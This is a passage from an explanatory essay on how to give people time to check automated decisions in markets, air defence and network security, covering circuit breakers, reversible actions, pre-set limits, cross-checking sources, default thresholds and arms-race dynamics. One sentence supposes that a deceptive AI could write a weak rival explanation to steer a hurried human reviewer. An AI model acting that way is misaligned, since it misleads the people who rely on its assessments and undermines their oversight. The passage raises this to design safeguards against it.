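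The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been working on elements of a possible agreement but has not settled whether it would be binding. Kahn notes that the group recognises automation bias as a problem in its draft, known as the rolling text. The group is due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

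Drafts have called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. States with such different interests may not be able to agree on anything stricter. The wording also has an advantage over a fixed number of seconds, because a mortar shell allows much less time for a decision than a parked truck. But it would let each state decide for itself whether an officer who switched on automatic mode an hour before an attack had exercised enough control.

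## What can give people time to check, and what does it cost?

Requiring human judgement doesn't give people the time to exercise it. Six measures can help. Some give people longer to decide, some let a person correct the machine's first step afterwards, and others move the checking to before the alarm or build it into the machine. All of them have drawbacks, which often fall on people who don't gain any time.

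### Stopping the clock

An exchange can give people time to check by halting trading in its own market. The main tool is a *circuit breaker*, which *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (2020), a working paper from the EU markets regulator ESMA, defines as a mechanism that monitors prices continuously and halts trading when one passes a preset level. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Staff can use 15 minutes to test a price feed or ask a company about a rumour, which the five-second pause of 2010 didn't allow. The US breaker responds only to falls, so it could not have interrupted the false tariff rally of April 2025.

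The prospect of a halt can also make people hurry. Investors can't sell once trading stops, so some sell early, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known example. Under a new circuit-breaker rule, a 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the times in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the fall reached 5% at 1:12 p.m. and 7% at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after the restart. The market was open for about 13 minutes that day, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

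The breaker probably didn't start the slump. The regulator's spokesman denied it was the main cause but said it did more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) points to another cause, the coming end of a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders. It also notes that the same breaker would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer, so the trigger was set very close to ordinary swings.

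Jian and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a level that would trigger a trading halt, whereas distance to the same level made no difference in a comparison period without circuit breakers. Orders demanding an immediate trade also increased before a halt, but the offers available to meet them did not. Ordinary volatility and the chance of an ordinary fall stayed the same, however, and the evidence comes from only two bad days. Other researchers disagree about the same episode. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* reports no magnet effect between the two triggers, while Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) conclude that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

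Evidence from American markets is also mixed. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to predict the magnet effect. In tests on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, prices swung more and trading increased as the market neared a trigger. Some of this may be due to bad news rather than the breaker, because markets get close to a 7% fall on days when the news is very bad.

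In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in ten days. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices were more volatile just after each restart, but that investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares, and concludes that the halts helped. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Chen saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market before the halts and thinks the market would probably have coped without them. Chen advises regulators to set triggers well outside a market's normal swings and to look for disorderly trading instead of relying on prices alone.

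That advice also suits people who have to check something. A halt is most useful when they can answer their question in a few minutes, such as whether a price feed is broken. When a pandemic is causing the fall, everyone already knows the reason, and a halt mainly stops people from selling. Investors in Taiwan complained that long cooling-off periods kept them from adjusting their holdings during sell-offs, and the exchange has shortened those periods, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity*.

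Price bands are a milder tool. American exchanges now block trades in a large company's shares at prices more than about 5% above or below the average of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A band like this would have prevented the one-cent trades of the Flash Crash without closing the rest of the market.

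Exchanges can also slow trading slightly all the time. The American exchange IEX uses a *speed bump*, a coil of cable that delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) propose batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second, with a single price for all the trades in each auction.

Neither tool gives people time to check, since a person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button. But a tenth of a second is "a long time for a computer", according to the slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, so firms could run more checks on each order without losing a race. Budish, Cramton and Shim also told the US futures regulator that they expected batching to make very short crashes less likely, because more buyers and sellers would be waiting at each price.

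The closest thing to a test of batch auctions came in 2020, when Taiwan's exchange switched from them to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, found that investors then lost substantially more to better-informed or faster traders, and that a fall in other trading costs offset only part of this. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and reported cheaper trading and steadier prices after the switch. Citadel Securities is a trading firm with a stake in continuous markets. The switch also coincided with the start of the pandemic, which makes any before-and-after comparison unreliable.

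### Making the first step reversible

In air defence and network security, where nobody can pause events, a machine can take a first step that a person can undo. This works best in computer security, where software can disconnect a suspicious laptop in a second and an analyst can then spend ten minutes on the evidence before reconnecting it.

To keep the step reversible, staff need a way to reconnect a machine that doesn't rely on the connection that was cut, which many victims of the faulty McAfee update lacked. Staff also need a cap on how many machines the software can cut off without asking a person. With a cap of 20 laptops, the faulty rule in the earlier example would have cost about $1,000 instead of at least $500,000. But an intruder could use up the cap by triggering 20 false alarms and then start the real attack.

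Trades are harder to undo. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately, but this "kill functionality" doesn't cover completed trades. Cancelling a completed trade takes the shares away from a buyer who did nothing wrong and may already have sold them on. During the Flash Crash, the possibility that trades would be cancelled also helped to keep firms out of the market, which added to the shortage of buyers.

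A crew can't undo an interceptor's hit, but it can launch early, keep checking during the flight, and abort if it finds contrary evidence. Suppose a crew must launch within 20 seconds, the interceptor flies for 30, and an abort order works until five seconds before impact. The crew then has 45 seconds to find contrary evidence instead of 20. If it needs 10 seconds to understand an alert and 20 for each check, the extra time lets it make one check instead of none. An abort in flight may have saved the second jet near the Gettysburg, if AP is right that the ship stopped the missile.

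A modern Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, and each one a crew wastes leaves fewer for the next attack. Launching also means the missile will destroy its target unless somebody stops it, and a crew busy with other tracks may never return to that decision. Against aircraft and slow drones, commanders can first send a radio warning or a fighter to look. A ballistic missile leaves no time for these steps, but sounding the sirens is always reversible and protects people even if the crew holds fire.

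### Judging earlier

People can also decide in advance what a machine may do without their approval. Trading has the most detailed rules for this. The EU standard requires firms to set limits before they deploy an algorithm, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise the deployment. Commanders could limit an air-defence system in a similar way.

| Limit | Trading algorithm (EU standard) | Air-defence system (invented example) |
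|---|---|---|
| Place | Number of trading venues | A sector with no civil flight corridors |
| Type | Number of financial instruments | Steeply descending tracks only |
| Amount | Price, value and number of orders, and size of positions | Four shots |
| Time | No expiry, but a yearly review | Two hours, or until a friendly aircraft takes off |

The American equivalent is the market-access rule, which the US securities regulator, the SEC, announced in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). It applies to brokers that trade directly on exchanges or let customers do so. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), their systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive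 control, so a customer in a hurry can't switch them off. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. This certification builds on periodic tests of the controls, according to *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body.

Such limits add almost no delay to trading, because software can compare an order with a number almost instantly. But a rule doesn't protect a firm that applies it badly. The market-access rule was already in force when Knight Capital lost $460 million in 2012, and Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under it. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't linked the limit to anything that could block an order.

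The EU standard also lets a firm push through an order blocked for exceeding a limit, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. A second person therefore checks the order, and the only time pressure comes from the trader. Citigroup's pop-up, by contrast, let the trader who made the mistake override 646 warnings about it.

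ESMA still bases its supervision on this standard. In February it published a non-binding guide for national supervisors that covers pre-trade controls and includes a section on AI (ESMA, 2026). The rules for exchanges may become stricter. CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies* summarises a draft that would require every venue to have trading halts, price collars or something similar.

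The limit on shots matters most if a weapon system is wrong about a whole group of targets. With a limit of four, a system that mistakes ten returning aircraft for missiles can fire at only four of them before a person has to look again. But if all ten are missiles, the same limit is dangerous, because stopping the other six depends on how fast the crew can renew permission. A commander who expects large salvoes will want a high limit, but the system could then fire at more aircraft by mistake.

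An authorisation also goes out of date. On the Gettysburg, an officer chose automatic fire before some friendly aircraft returned early. An expiry time would have helped only if it happened to fall before they returned. It is safer to tie the permission to the fact it depends on, in this case the flight schedule, so that it lapses as soon as the schedule changes. That requires a reliable link between the people who schedule flights and the people who control the weapons, which the Gettysburg did not have.

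### A second source that machines compare

A person may need two minutes to call another unit, but software can compare two sets of data in milliseconds. Airliners broadcast their position by radio. If the Iranian air-defence unit's software had compared that broadcast with the unit's radar data in January 2020, it could have shown at once that the two directions for flight 752 differed by about 107 degrees. An enemy can fake the broadcast, so a match wouldn't prove that an aircraft is harmless, but a mismatch would have been a good reason to call for help or check the radar.

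The EU standard requires European trading firms to make this kind of comparison by reconciling their own logs with records from exchanges, brokers and clearing houses. They must do it in real time where those parties supply the data in real time. A fault in a firm's router can't alter the exchange's records, so those records are independent evidence.

Alerts about unexpected trading must appear within five seconds of the event. A parallel EU standard for exchanges, published on EUR-Lex, sets the same limit. At Knight's average rate, five seconds would have meant about 7,500 trades and a loss of $850,000, far less than the $460 million it lost. But somebody has to act on the alert to limit the loss, and the standard requires this only "as soon as possible". Citigroup's monitoring team, for instance, did not pass on the alerts it received.

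Someone must also decide in advance what the machine does when its sources conflict. Suppose each of two sensors detects 95% of real missiles and mislabels 1% of harmless tracks as missiles.

| Rule for firing | Real missiles engaged | Harmless tracks fired at, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough, and there is only one | 95% | 100 |
| Both must agree, no shared errors | 90% | 1 |
| Both must agree, a fifth of false labels shared | 90% | 21 |
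| Either is enough, no shared errors | 99.75% | 199 |

Requiring sensors to agree before the defender fires prevents nearly all mistaken shots if the sensors fail for different reasons, but it doubles the number of missiles missed. If the sensors share a fifth of their false labels, mistaken shots fall by a factor of about five instead of a hundred, and the defender still misses twice as many missiles. A buyer who hasn't measured the shared errors may therefore get less protection than they paid for.

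To measure how often two sources share errors, testers can collect cases where the first source was wrong and count how often the second made the same mistake. If it made none in 30 cases, they can be about 95% confident that it shares fewer than a tenth of the first source's errors. But finding 30 errors is difficult. If the first source errs once in 1,000 tracks, testers would need about 30,000 tracks with known answers. They can speed this up by feeding the first source false data, but then they test only the faults they thought of.

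Checking against a second source works well in fields with several sensors or outside records, including all three discussed here. It works less well for a language model's written assessment, unless the software can compare the claims in the assessment with the raw logs or sensor data.

### Choosing the default

Designers can choose the default action with the rule applied earlier to doubtful radar tracks and laptops. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C_false the harm from acting on a false alarm, and C_miss the harm from ignoring a real threat. Acting costs (1 − p) × C_false on average and doing nothing costs p × C_miss, so the system should act when

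p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Making the first step reversible lowers C_false, which justifies acting on weaker evidence.

The inputs are often guesses, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If a mistaken shot would kill two people, the threshold is about 4% when a missile would kill 50 but 29% when it would kill five. People also disagree about whose deaths count. A commander who counts only losses on her own side will put C_false close to zero for a foreign airliner and fire at almost anything. Governments should set these values openly and in peacetime, because otherwise an engineer effectively sets them when choosing a default.

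Planners can extend the rule to cover waiting for one more check. Let d be the chance that the check exposes a false alarm, and q the chance that a real threat gets through because of the delay. If the check never contradicts a true alarm, and firing would otherwise be the better choice, waiting is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × d × C_false > p × q × C_miss.

Suppose an alarm is as likely to be true as false, a check has a 0.7 chance of exposing a false one, firing at a false alarm would kill two people, and a missile that gets through would kill 50. Waiting for the check is then worthwhile only if it lets through fewer than about 3% of real missiles. Now suppose the track could be an airliner with 150 people on board, and the crew is 90% sure that it is a missile. Firing still beats doing nothing, because the crew is more than 75% sure, but it should wait for the check if the risk of letting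 a real missile through is no more than 23%. A crew can't work this out in a minute, but planners can do so in advance and write the answer into the crew's orders for each kind of airspace.

In trading, the EU standard requires a throttle that counts how often a strategy has run and automatically disables the system after a preset number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This should catch faults like Knight's, where an old program sent the same orders again and again. Staff wouldn't need to understand the cause before the trading stopped. But a working program might also reach the limit on a very busy day and stop when its buying would have been useful.

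An opponent who learns the default can exploit it. If a battery fires when nobody answers, cheap decoys will empty its launchers, and if it holds fire, jamming the crew's communications may be enough to get a missile through. Defenders can vary the default or keep it secret, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the choice was reasonable.

### Showing what else it could be

People who have time to check may still be shown only one option. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), an article by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this problem from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the machine's choice. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives, so the commander can only approve or reject the one that remains. Telling her to be more sceptical won't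 help, because she can't weigh an option she doesn't know about.

Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. He adds some changes to how people work:

- One person finds the target and another authorises the attack.
- The screen hides the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement.
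- Questioning a target takes no more clicks than approving it.
- The person who authorises a strike says in one sentence why this target qualifies now.

He reports no trial of these changes. The experiments described earlier somewhat support hiding the score, because hurried people followed wrong advice less often when they had to answer before seeing the machine's recommendation. They give less support for adding information, since neither transparent displays nor fluent explanations solved the problem.

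A display for people in a hurry should probably show little more than the AI's assessment, the main rival explanation and the best fact in the rival's favour. "Missile 70%, aircraft 30%, climbing, no launch detected by satellite" takes under three seconds to read. The percentages are useful only if tests have shown that about 70% of tracks with that label were missiles. If a single AI writes both the assessment and the case against it, a deceptive one could supply a rival explanation that is easy to dismiss, so the contrary fact should come directly from a sensor or log.

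Talbert accepts that these measures take staff and time, that people may turn them into empty rituals, and that some are impractical when defenders have only seconds to act. The measures suit planned strikes, intelligence analysis and slower security investigations.

### Does the side that pauses lose?

The main objection to most of these measures is that an opponent may not adopt them. The Cipher Brief makes this argument about human review, but it supports leaving decisions to people in planning, logistics and most intelligence work. It calls the case for removing people easier to make in cyber defence than in lethal attacks, because fewer lives are directly at stake.

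In the formula for waiting, q is the chance of losing because of the delay. The objection holds when a pause greatly raises q. Pausing is then usually a mistake, as it is for a crew facing a ballistic missile, a defender whose intruder is moving to the next computer, or a trader racing to trade at an outdated price. But q is close to zero when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, and low when a defender has already blocked an attack and is considering retaliation. An hour of review also adds little risk when a company has days to install a fix, although it would matter much more if attackers came to need only minutes to exploit a flaw, as the Zero Day Clock projects for 2028.

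Limits set beforehand, automatic comparison of two sources and a well-chosen default all work at machine speed, so they barely slow the defender. The objection about lost speed applies mainly to human approval of each action and to displays that take time to read.

An opponent who never checks is also easier to fool. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real targets. The attacking force reportedly lost about half its strength. Talbert concedes the details are thin, and the accounts don't show whether a slower attacker would have done better. Still, every shot at a decoy uses up ammunition and time, so the faster side isn't always ahead.

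Mutual limits can help when both sides would prefer to check but neither dares to do so alone. Two rival fleets might each be safer if both confirmed a target before firing, but each does worst if it checks while the other fires immediately. Both will then skip the check and end up worse off than if both had checked. Batch auctions solve the same problem for traders because the exchange imposes the delay on everyone and can see every order. One exchange acting alone might lose business to faster ones, so a regulator may have to require the delay at every exchange.

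States have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can make every trader pause, and they can hardly verify how long a rival's officers take to decide. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country can inspect the other's command software, and either could change its own overnight.

Limits on things that inspectors can count are more promising. In the 1980s, American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could have reached Soviet targets in roughly ten minutes. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors watched both sides destroy them. The longer-range missiles that remained on land needed up to half an hour, so the treaty gave leaders more time without regulating how they made decisions.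 That time can disappear again if a country withdraws, as the United States did in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Agreements to keep warships or aircraft further apart would also add seconds by adding distance. Treaties don't bind criminals who break into computer networks, so their victims have to rely on reversible steps and on limits they set for their own machines.
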